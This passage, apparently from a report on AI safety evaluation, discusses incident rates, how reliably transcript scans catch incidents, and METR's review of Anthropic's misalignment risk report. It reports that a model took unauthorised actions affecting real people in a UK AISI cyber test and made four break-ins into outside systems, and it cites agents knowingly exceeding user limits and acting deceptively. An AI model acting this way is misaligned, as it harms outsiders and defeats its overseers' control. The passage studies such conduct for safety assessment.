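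The researchers hadn't validated the judge against human experts, so the exact scores are uncertain. Still, the result suggests that harm could rise with no change in the rate of flagged replies if more vulnerable people start using the model.

Incident records give more direct evidence of harm. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 35%. The report is unusually informative because it gives the number of runs, but the figure covers one task under conditions that ordinary users don't have.

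The number of opportunities is usually much harder to establish. After finding its four break-ins, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The right denominator for a break-in rate is the number of runs in which the model had a chance to reach an outside system. Dividing four by 481 million would give a meaningless rate, since the model probably had no such chance in most of those transcripts.

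The count of incidents also depends on how the transcripts are searched. Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed a set that had internet access, and so missed the fourth break-in. The larger scan found all four again, which is reassuring but weak evidence that it catches most incidents. A scan that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time, and any still undetected are probably harder to spot.

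A comparison should account for the severity of incidents as well as their number. In a June 2026 progress report, METR (2026) charted incidents by how far the agent knowingly exceeded its user's limits and how deceptive it was. A safety test might predict only one of these, so a study linking test scores to incidents should keep them separate.

A study comparing predicted misbehaviour with deployment records would need a safety score for each model from before its release, and the rate of later incidents per comparable opportunity to misbehave. To have an 80% chance of detecting that one model's rate is twice another's, it would need roughly 25 incidents from the safer model and 50 from the other. Ranking ten models would take far more. Minor incidents are common enough to supply these numbers, but a study that used them to predict serious incidents would be relying on another proxy.

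### What a clean assessment can rule out

Developers already rely on evidence of this kind when they judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's August report argues that its models are very unlikely to have severe, general misalignment that the company hasn't noticed. The report bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers trained models to be misaligned, an analysis of how the current models were trained, and the company's alignment tests.

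METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, not because the safeguards or alignment training had been shown to work. The reviewers considered Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the report's public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

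The doubt about detection matters most, because a clean assessment is more informative the more likely it was to find a problem. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, and the assessment never raises a false alarm. A clean result lowers that estimate to about 1% if the assessment catches 95% of misaligned models, but only to about 11% if it catches half.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR didn't test the models itself for this purpose. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. An argument that rests on limited capability also weakens as models become more capable, and developers will then need alignment tests with a known rate of catching misaligned models.
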